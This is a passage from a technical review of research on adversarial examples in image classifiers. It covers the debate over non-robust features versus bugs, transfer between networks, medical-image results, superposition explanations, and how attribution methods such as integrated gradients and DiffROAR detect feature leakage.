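The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims and published their comments in 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently rebuilt the relabelling experiment, and that no attempted replication failed.

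Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust information had leaked into the relabelled images. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. These features are weighted sums of pixels, so he could calculate exactly how far an attack could move them and certify that they were robust to $L_2$ changes of 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only those ten features.

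With random targets, this classifier reached 23.5% on ordinary test images, well above chance. With the fixed permutation, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected if the robust features pointed to the wrong classes. Goh calls 23.5% a weak lower bound on leakage, because a deep network might pick up leaked robust features that a linear one can't. He compares it with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of the accuracy than he suggests.

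In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that leakage is a valid concern and say it was one of the main reasons for building the permutation set. They still conclude from the random targets that attacks alter features of the data and that networks can learn from images that look mislabelled to people. They rely on the permutation set for the claim that non-robust features are enough by themselves. That seems right, since Goh's own test found no leakage in that set.

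They go further and say that the permutation set shows networks preferring non-robust features to robust ones. This is less secure. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the experiment with a smaller network, only ten PGD steps and different budgets:

| Attack used to make the training set | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, $L_2$ 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
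| Nakkiran, $L_2$ 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |

In the last row, the network followed the robust features more often than the non-robust ones. It still gave the true label far more often than a network that had learned only the visible shapes would, so it clearly learned something from the non-robust features. But which kind a network follows more often depends on how the attack builds the images.

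### Could the labels alone carry the information?

Another objection is that the alterations might be unnecessary. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it still made many mistakes. He labelled the training images with this network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 images whose labels were wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

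Wallace also used a digit classifier to label photographs of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these photographs and labels classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly. He concludes that the relabelling experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns another's behaviour from its outputs, even when those outputs are wrong.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the transfer of useful features between networks is exactly what they propose. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and the next network then learns the same association from that wrong label. Green is quite possibly a robust feature, though, so Wallace's result does show that learning from wrong labels isn't enough to prove that the learned features are non-robust.

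This explanation doesn't apply to the permutation set. In Wallace's data, the wrong label depends on the individual image, so the choice of label carries information about the first network. Under the permutation, every dog is labelled "frog" regardless of the first network's output for that image, so only the small changes to the pixels can carry information about the first network's features.

Nakkiran points out that the same alterations could sabotage a training set whose labels are all correct. Suppose an attacker shifts every dog image slightly towards "frog" but keeps the label "dog". The network then learns to associate the non-robust features of frogs with the label "dog". Going by the original CIFAR-10 result, changes with an $L_2$ norm of at most 0.5 would make the network mislabel 43.7% of ordinary test images in this way.

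### Attacks that transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture. This may happen because both networks have learned the same non-robust features from the same kind of data, so altering those features affects both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from this. They made a permutation set by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image network, and trained five architectures on it. An architecture that scores well on the ordinary test set after this training must be good at learning the features the attack altered. Ordinarily trained networks of that architecture should therefore be easier to fool with attacks made for the ResNet-50. The results followed this pattern, even when an attack counted as a success only if it produced a chosen wrong label. However, five architectures is a small sample, and a network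 that resembles a ResNet-50 in any relevant way might score high on both measures.

Nakkiran provides a stronger test because he changed the attack and kept the architecture fixed. He searched for image alterations that would make one network choose the target class while ten others, trained from different random starts, kept the correct one. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these alterations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but produced the target class in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Alterations made with ordinary PGD transferred to a new network 52.1% of the time.

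He then made a permutation set with the non-transferring attack. A network trained on it gave the true label for 2.5% of ordinary test images and the shifted label for 75.9%. The alterations from this attack gave the network nothing useful to learn. This supports the link between transfer and useful non-robust features, though it also shows that some adversarial examples don't involve such features.

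### How much does an ordinary network use them?

These results show that a classifier can be fairly accurate using only non-robust features, but not how much an ordinary network uses them when robust features also indicate the same label. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) examines this by evaluating networks at different points in training, using test images meant to contain only one kind of feature. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a collection of house numbers), networks mostly learned non-robust features under ordinary training. Adversarial training suppressed these and strengthened the robust ones.

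The measurement depends on how well the two sets of test images separate robust from non-robust features. Following Ilyas and colleagues, one set comes from an ordinary network and the other from an adversarially trained one. Matching the ordinary network's activations preserves whatever features that network uses, which may include robust ones, so the "non-robust" score could be too high.

### Biomedical images

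Medical imaging is a useful place to ask whether non-robust features are worth keeping, because a lower error rate on ordinary scans matters to patients. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The tasks covered tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST), all at 32 by 32 pixels.

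For each task, they trained a network normally and kept the training images that it classified correctly. They then chose a random target class for each image and altered the image with 100 steps of PGD towards that class, within an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They trained a new network on the altered images, using the target classes as labels. It scored well above chance on the original test images in all five tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chance is 50%). Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so a common class can't dominate.

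Random targets allow robust features to leak, and Mouton and colleagues don't run a version with a fixed permutation of the labels. But they describe the whole training set as looking mislabelled, which implies that the target always differs from the true class. If so, every image in the two-class pneumonia task must get the opposite label. That would amount to a fixed permutation, so leaked robust features could not explain the 81.62% result.

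They also trained robust networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stable outputs under attack. To see how the networks coped with poorer images, they used MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with added noise, blur, changed contrast, compression and other damage. The results for two of the tasks show how much was at stake:

| Task and training | Ordinary images | Damaged images | AutoAttack, $L_\infty$ 4/255 |
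|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised accuracy on damaged images in every task except PneumoniaMNIST. The networks trained only on altered images had almost no robust accuracy, and most of them did only slightly better than guessing on damaged images. Their poor performance on damaged images was not inevitable, because a feature that an attacker can reverse might still have survived ordinary blur or noise.

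Adversarial training also makes learning harder in other ways, so the lost accuracy doesn't exactly measure what non-robust features contribute. Still, Mouton and colleagues suggest keeping these features when accuracy on familiar images is the only goal, and avoiding them when image quality may shift or a doctor needs to understand the prediction. They leave open whether clinicians would accept lower accuracy in return for a more stable and interpretable network.

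Whether the ordinary network is more accurate for a hospital depends on how often the hospital's images differ from the training data. On the OctMNIST figures, it is more accurate overall if fewer than about 24% of the scans are as damaged as those in MedMNIST-C. On PathMNIST, the threshold is about 37%. Mouton and colleagues did not try also training the ordinary networks on blurred and noisy images, which might raise both thresholds. They tested only artificial damage, so their results don't show how the networks would perform on images from a new scanner.

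## Do non-robust features belong to the data or to the model?

A network trained only on attacked and relabelled images can still classify ordinary photographs, so at least some of what an attack alters is not specific to the network under attack. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are properties of the data. These features predict the label in unaltered photographs, so even a faultless network could benefit from using them. If they are right, reducing overfitting or improving the optimiser won't be enough to make classifiers robust.

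The alternative is that attacks exploit bugs, meaning weaknesses of one trained network that don't correspond to anything useful in the images. Despite the original paper's title, Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to rule bugs out. They claim only that bugs can't explain all adversarial examples.

### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran suspected that PGD exploits both bugs and useful features. Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so blue helps predict "plane", and an attack that pushes a photograph of a dog towards that class probably makes it slightly bluer. The rest of the change may affect only the network under attack.

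His non-transferring attack, which has to fool one network $f$ but not ten others $f_i$, is designed to cancel the part that carries over. Within the budget, it looks for the image that minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

Here $t$ is the target class and $y$ is the correct label. The first term pushes $f$ towards "plane", while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting "dog". A bluer image would push all eleven networks towards "plane", so the second term works against that change. The changes that remain are mostly ones that only $f$ responds to.

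An $L_2$ budget of 2.5 gave much the same result as the $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Only 1.7% of the attacks transferred to a newly trained network, and a network trained on a permutation set made with the attacks gave the true label for 2.8% of ordinary test images.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tried random targets, so that the visible shapes neither help nor mislead the new network. With random targets, training on PGD's alterations gave 62.0% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while training on alterations that don't transfer gave 11.3%, barely above chance.

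Nakkiran also built a dataset meant to contain no fragile patterns. Each image is all white or all black, coded as +1 or −1, with noise of up to 0.1 on every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Adding up the pixels identifies the colour even if an attacker moves every pixel by almost 0.9. He trained a ResNet18, a fairly small image network, to fit 99.9% of its 10,000 training images. Yet a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test image.

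After one pass through the training data, the same network was still robust. Nakkiran argues that it later had to make its output change very sharply between neighbouring images to fit the wrong labels. The loss of robustness required both the pixel noise and the label noise.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and call the black and white squares a neat demonstration of what theory had already predicted. The results are compatible with their argument, which requires only that some attacks exploit useful features, and fixing every bug would not stop those attacks.

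Nakkiran raises a harder objection to the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that under it every dataset has non-robust features. For the squares, one such feature is a function that returns the correct colour if every pixel is within 0.1 of +1 or −1, and the opposite colour otherwise. It is right about every image in the dataset, but an attacker can reverse it by pushing a single pixel just outside that range, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though the data seem to have no fragile pattern.

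No one would expect a network to learn this function, but excluding it relies on a fact about networks, namely which functions they tend to learn. The claim that non-robust features belong to the data is therefore most convincing for patterns that many different networks learn.

### Do the features help under other kinds of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels. They compared ordinary supervised training with three self-supervised methods:

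- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same image.
- Masked autoencoding hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds noise to images and trains the network to remove it.

They built robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, as Ilyas and colleagues did, and trained networks on each version with all four methods. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation and tested it on ordinary images. To allow for differences between the methods, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy after training on the original images.

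The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robustified set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. Ilyas and colleagues' supervised results on the two sets had been almost equal. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training and aren't truly useful.

They also took non-robust features from the self-supervised networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

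| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked autoencoder | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion network | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

In each row, the features worked best under the method they came from, though the masked autoencoder's features worked almost equally well under contrastive learning. Similarly, attacks transferred poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same, but well between three architectures trained with labels.

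Some of this poor transfer came from the way Li and colleagues set up the attack. An attack on the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal representation away from that of the original image, reduced it to 33.20%. A large difference remained, since an attack on the classification loss reduced accuracy to 0.78%, but Li and colleagues accept that the boundary between methods isn't absolute.

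Their conclusion also depends on a different meaning of "useful". Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and the training method does not affect that correlation. A self-supervised network learns its representation without labels. If an image shows a truck but contains a faint pattern that predicts "dog", a masked autoencoder does well by reconstructing the truck and gains little from representing the pattern. The low scores may therefore show that these methods ignore faint patterns that do predict the label. That would still be important, because it would mean that a network's reliance on non-robust features depends on how it learns as well as on the data.

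### Small parts of meaningful patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful patterns, whereas both sides of this dispute tend to treat them as separate from what people see. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, predicts "dog" because dogs have noses, but an attacker can alter it without hiding the dog. Other non-robust features might be dataset artefacts unrelated to the animal.

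To test this, the researchers trained networks on attacked and relabelled images, where only non-robust features should help, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of features had nothing in common, the networks should have done no better than chance. After training with random targets, they scored 21% to 23% on robustified CIFAR-10 images and 24% to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%.

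To rule out leaked robust features, the researchers also used a fixed permutation. The score on CIFAR-10 was 11% to 14%, which is weak evidence. On the nine-class ImageNet it was 22% to 24%, about twice the chance level.

The non-robust features that Crawford and colleagues found in robustified images could also explain these scores, though they may be parts of larger patterns.

The way attacks transfer between networks provides some further support. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* compared attacks made on an ordinary network with attacks made on a network that had undergone very mild adversarial training. The attacks made on the adversarially trained network were much better at causing other, ordinary networks to output a chosen wrong label. Mild adversarial training may make a network rely more on parts of meaningful patterns that many networks also use, and less on more arbitrary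 patterns.

### How many attacks use non-robust features?

Nakkiran showed that bugs exist, but not how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford and colleagues estimated this from the average output $\tilde f$ of four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starts. For each successful attack, they calculated

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

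The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the averaged outputs before and after the attack. This distance measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The denominator $\rho$ is the average distance between ordinary images of the original class and the target class. If an attack makes the first network classify a dog as a frog and scores 1, the other networks' outputs change about as much as if a real frog had replaced the dog. If the score is near 0, their outputs hardly change, so the attack is probably a bug of the first network.

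The table shows the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters change slightly.

| $L_\infty$ budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
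| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget were bugs, but almost none were at 8/255. The share of bugs also fell on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. After adversarial training, bugs made up a high share of successful attacks, but far fewer attacks succeeded, so the network didn't necessarily have more bugs overall. Under attack at 5/255, the adversarially trained network classified 78.8% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary one.

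SAM raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but Crawford and colleagues found that it had not made the network use more robust features. The average $L_\infty$ change needed to alter the features that the networks share was 0.013 after both ordinary training and SAM, and 0.051 after adversarial training. SAM had apparently removed bugs and left the non-robust features as fragile as before. Better robust accuracy at a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a network relies less on non-robust features.

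The shares describe which attacks PGD happens to find, not how many weaknesses a network has. At 8/255, PGD found almost no bugs in the ordinary network, but Nakkiran's attack, which is designed to find them, succeeded on almost every image at the same budget.

The measure also assumes that networks with different random starts learn the same useful features. If only one of five networks learns a predictive pattern, an attack on that pattern counts as a bug, while a fault that all five share because of their architecture counts as a feature. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when training runs differ a lot, and that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a spectrum.

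They did, however, check the distinction in another way, by randomly flipping, cropping, slightly rotating and recolouring the attacked images, as they had done with the images during training. PGD's images kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images from the non-transferring attack went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time, which suggests that this attack's effect depended on a very exact arrangement of pixels.

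### Superposition

A network might also be fragile because of how it stores information. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often use "feature" for a concept that a network represents as a direction in its activations, such as "contains fur". Superposition means that a network stores more of these concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. If $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the network's reading of concept $j$ is

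$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other concepts. It is usually small because any one image contains only a few concepts, but an attacker can create combinations that rarely occur.

For example, suppose a network has to pick the largest of four numbers but has only two internal dimensions. It can represent the four numbers by the directions up, right, down and left. Since up and down are opposites, as are right and left, the first number's score is the first number minus the third, and the second number's score is the second minus the fourth. For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0), these scores are 0.5 and 0.4, and the network correctly picks the first number. If an attacker raises the third number to 0.2, the first is still the largest, but its score falls to 0.3 and the network picks the second.

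The data here contain no non-robust features, because the correct answer depends only on which number is largest. A network with four internal dimensions could score each number separately, and an attacker could then change its answer only by changing which number is largest.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied a toy model of this kind. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the model had as many internal dimensions as classes. When it had fewer, PGD's changes closely matched the direction predicted from the interference, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

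The data still mattered, because correlations between the inputs influenced how the toy model arranged its directions. With uncorrelated inputs, different training runs gave different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred between runs. With strongly correlated inputs, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained real image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, they measured how each attack affected the classes it wasn't aimed at, and compared this with the effect predicted from interference in the last layer. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between the classes in the last layer can't be the only cause. They conclude that superposition is sufficient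 to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. When they made it store more features, its vulnerability rose, except for a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training made it store fewer features.

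Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a real network, so they tested only whether adversarial training reduces it in ResNet18s trained on ImageNet. They had to measure it indirectly, with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a network's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer ways might also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not any features overlap.

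### Does adversarial training discard non-robust features?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this work with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He used the same type of toy model, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. After adversarial training, the model stored all the robust features and none of the non-robust ones at all four levels of sparsity he tried. At two of these levels, the model stored all 100 features after ordinary training.

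The set-up made this striking match likely. The toy model has no labels, so its "non-robust" features are weak signals that don't predict a class. They also contribute very little to the reconstruction error. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length of the input, or about 0.9 when 90% of the features are switched off. That is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have, so the attack could overwhelm any of them.

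In an earlier experiment, Elimadi gave all 100 features the same strength, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did. A network can therefore drop features under adversarial training even when all of them are equally strong. This work does not test whether a real classifier drops the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust.

### Which claims can be true together?

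Distinguishing a pattern's properties from a network's use of it reconciles most of these claims. The images and the perturbation budget determine whether a faint ripple in the fur predicts "dog" and whether a small change can reverse it. Whether a network relies on the ripple also depends on its architecture and training, as the self-supervised results suggest. The same network can also have bugs, so Ilyas and colleagues can accept Nakkiran's attack without giving up their own claim.

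The idea that superposition is the main cause is harder to reconcile with the permutation experiment, in which networks learned to recognise ordinary images by training on attacked images with the wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful parts of the network, but they don't test this. If they are right, superposition would explain how an attack reaches useful features, but those features would still have to exist in the data.

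Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how a network stores it. This is plausible for a large shape, because interference could cause a network to misread the shape even though no small change to the image can hide it. The argument doesn't apply to the ripple, because an attacker can reverse the ripple in the image, however the network stores it. Reducing interference would therefore protect the network's reading of the shape, but to be robust the network would also have to stop using the ripple.

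## Can attribution methods tell the two kinds apart?

To find out whether a network uses the ripple in the fur, researchers need to see which parts of an image affect its output. An attribution method scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to an output, usually the logit of the predicted class. Researchers often display the scores as a heat map over the image. Attribution methods make different assumptions and can disagree even about a function of a single pixel.

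### Four ways to score a pixel

Occlusion sets a region $S$ to zero and records how much the output $f$ falls:

$$A_S = f(x) - f(x_{[S=0]})$$

Attribution methods that set a region to zero assume that this is equivalent to removing it. The plain input gradient, $\nabla_x f(x)$, needs no replacement value, but it describes only the effect of very small changes. Heat maps based on it usually rank pixels by the size of the derivative and ignore its sign.

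Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, combined the two ideas in a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

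"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates the need for integrated gradients with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the baseline $x'$ is 0 and the input $x$ is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, although moving from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients instead uses the average derivative along the path from the baseline to the input. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. With many pixels, the attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

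SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(z)\big]$$

SmoothGrad needs no baseline, but the user has to choose the noise level $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the noisy copies of the input 2 fall below 1, where the derivative is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. With $\sigma = 0.1$, almost none do, so the score is practically zero.

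The methods also divide credit differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give the first pixel 1 and the second 0, because the first is smaller all along the path from baseline to input. Occlusion gives each pixel 1, because zeroing either reduces the output to 0. A third method, which averages each pixel's effect over every order in which the pixels could be switched on, gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, admit that their preference for its answer over the third method's is somewhat subjective.

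Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. Integrated gradients multiply by $x_i - x_i'$, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero. This does little harm on MNIST, where the background is black, but a black bird's plumage would also score zero in a photograph. Yang and colleagues use SmoothGrad on CIFAR photographs because the right baseline is unclear there. However, they use integrated gradients on CelebA and Waterbirds, which have the same problem.

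Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a misbehaving network. For example, their heat map for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf, but the network might have used the leaf, since context can help identify an animal. They proved that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable pixels alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

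### Stability as a sign of robustness

Yang and colleagues count a feature as robust if its attribution stays about the same from one image to the next. They also want robust features to behave consistently whatever the class. A workable reading of this is that a feature's effect on each class should be steady across images. It can't mean that a feature should affect every class equally, because such a feature would not help the network decide. If removing a dog's ear lowered the dog, cat and frog logits all by 1.2, and these were the only classes, the probabilities would stay the same.

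This gives researchers no ready-made detector. They would need to choose the metric and the bound, which the definition leaves open, and know which pixels make up "the same feature" in each photograph. A person can outline an ear, but not a ripple too faint to see. The ripple also lies on the same pixels as the dog's flank, so setting those pixels to zero removes both. The other three methods have the same difficulty because they score pixels rather than the patterns they form.

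The leakage tests of Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the null block in BlockMNIST, a region that is uninformative by design. The tests can therefore show whether a network's attributions fall on a region that shouldn't matter, but they don't show that unstable attributions can reveal a previously unknown non-robust feature.

### Do large gradients mark the informative pixels?

Shah and colleagues tested an assumption behind many heat maps, that pixels with larger input gradients matter more to the prediction. Their test, DiffROAR, ranks the pixels of every image by gradient size and makes two new datasets. One keeps only the top-ranked share $k$ of the pixels, the other keeps only the bottom-ranked share, and both set all other pixels to zero. They then train a new network on each dataset and compare the test accuracies:

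$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

If the new networks score 70% on the top tenth of the pixels and 60% on the bottom tenth, DiffROAR is 0.10. A random ranking should give zero on average. A negative value means that the pixels with small gradients were more informative. Training new networks matters because the original network was never trained on images with most of their pixels missing. Without retraining, the results were inconsistent across architectures and datasets.

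The experiments used four benchmarks, including Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. The small networks in the table have two hidden layers.

| Benchmark | Network | DiffROAR, ordinary training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Small network | Positive | Positive and much larger |
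| Fashion MNIST | Small network | No better than random for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative when $k$ is below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative when $k$ is below 40% | Positive |

Increasing the budget in adversarial training raised DiffROAR on all four benchmarks. Three other architectures gave similar results on CIFAR-10. With $k$ at 20%, their scores were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, compared with about 15 after adversarial training at 6/255. Ranking pixels by signed gradients improved the score of an ordinary ResNet18, but the adversarially trained networks still scored higher.

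DiffROAR measures how much information about the label the kept pixels contain, which isn't quite the same as what the original network used, so Shah and colleagues have to assume that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. The test also can't rank features in a dataset where every feature is equally informative. Finally, the original network's prediction determines which pixels are kept, so the pattern of missing pixels might itself reveal the label.

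### The digit and the null block

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST so they would know in advance which pixels were informative. Only the digit carries information about the label, and it is equally likely to be in the top or bottom half of the image, with the null block in the other.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy on this task. But the input gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits as classes.

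Shah and colleagues suggest that a network's gradients highlight both the digit in the current image and the place where a digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They tested this with BlockMNIST-Top, a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block, as expected if leakage were the cause. They also ruled out random initialisation as the cause, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before it and uncorrelated with them.

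Leakage also occurred with five methods besides plain gradients, including occlusion, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. All five highlighted the null block in ordinary networks, but none did so when the digit was always at the top or when the network had been adversarially trained.

Zeroing the whole null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so a highlight there doesn't mean that the networks used the block to decide. The gradient correctly shows that the logit would respond if something like a digit began to appear there, but it misleads a person who takes the highlighted square as a reason for the prediction. Occlusion might highlight the block because zeroing part of it moves the logit slightly without changing the prediction.

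Yang and colleagues instead interpret leakage as a network wrongly giving importance to an irrelevant pattern to improve its accuracy. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the zeroing test. The null block shows only where the digit is, which is already clear from the digit itself.

### Leakage in a simple dataset

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified dataset. Each input consists of $d$ blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random:

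$$x = [\eta g_1,\; \eta g_2,\; \dots,\; y u^* + \eta g_j,\; \dots,\; \eta g_d]$$

Here $y$ is the label (+1 or −1), $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length 1, and each $\eta g_i$ is a little random noise. The last $d/2$ blocks never contain the signal.

Their theorem applies to infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and requires $\eta$ to be below $1/(10d)$. If training converges, it approaches a classifier that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. The theorem guarantees that at least one such classifier has a loss gradient that is the same non-zero size on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the rest. This gradient therefore identifies the blocks where the signal can appear, but not the block where it does.

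The simplest case has ten one-pixel blocks and no noise, so one input with label +1 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). A linear classifier can add up the first five pixels and return the sign of the total. It is always right, and its gradient is 1 on all five pixels, including the four that are zero in this image. Shah and colleagues found that an ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units also gave the five pixels equal weight.

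After adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.35, the same architecture highlighted only the pixel with the signal, probably because it had learned to ignore small pixel values. An attacker who lowers each of the five pixels by 0.35 reduces the linear classifier's total from 1 to −0.75, which reverses its answer. A network can resist this attack by ignoring any pixel between −0.35 and 0.35. It still detects the signal, which never falls below 0.65, and the four empty pixels have zero gradient because small changes to them don't affect the output.

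Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give those four pixels no credit even in the linear classifier, because their values equal the baseline. The null block in BlockMNIST contains bright lines, which can receive credit. How much credit a method gives an uninformative region therefore depends partly on the region's pixel values.

### Measuring leakage and testing heat maps

Shah and colleagues measured leakage as the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie in the null block. Yang and colleagues instead use the $L_2$ norm of the integrated gradients over the block, averaged over the images:

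$$M_{\text{leakage}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{nrob}}}\left\lVert\, x_{\text{nrob}} \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha\, x_{\text{nrob}};\theta)}{\partial x_{\text{nrob}}}\,d\alpha \right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_{\text{nrob}}$ stands for the pixels of the null block, and the baseline is zero. The ideal score is zero. Because the norm squares each attribution, positive and negative values can't cancel. If two pixels have attributions of 0.3 and −0.3, their total effect is zero, but the measure gives 0.42. A network can therefore have a high leakage score even if the null block as a whole hardly changes its logits.

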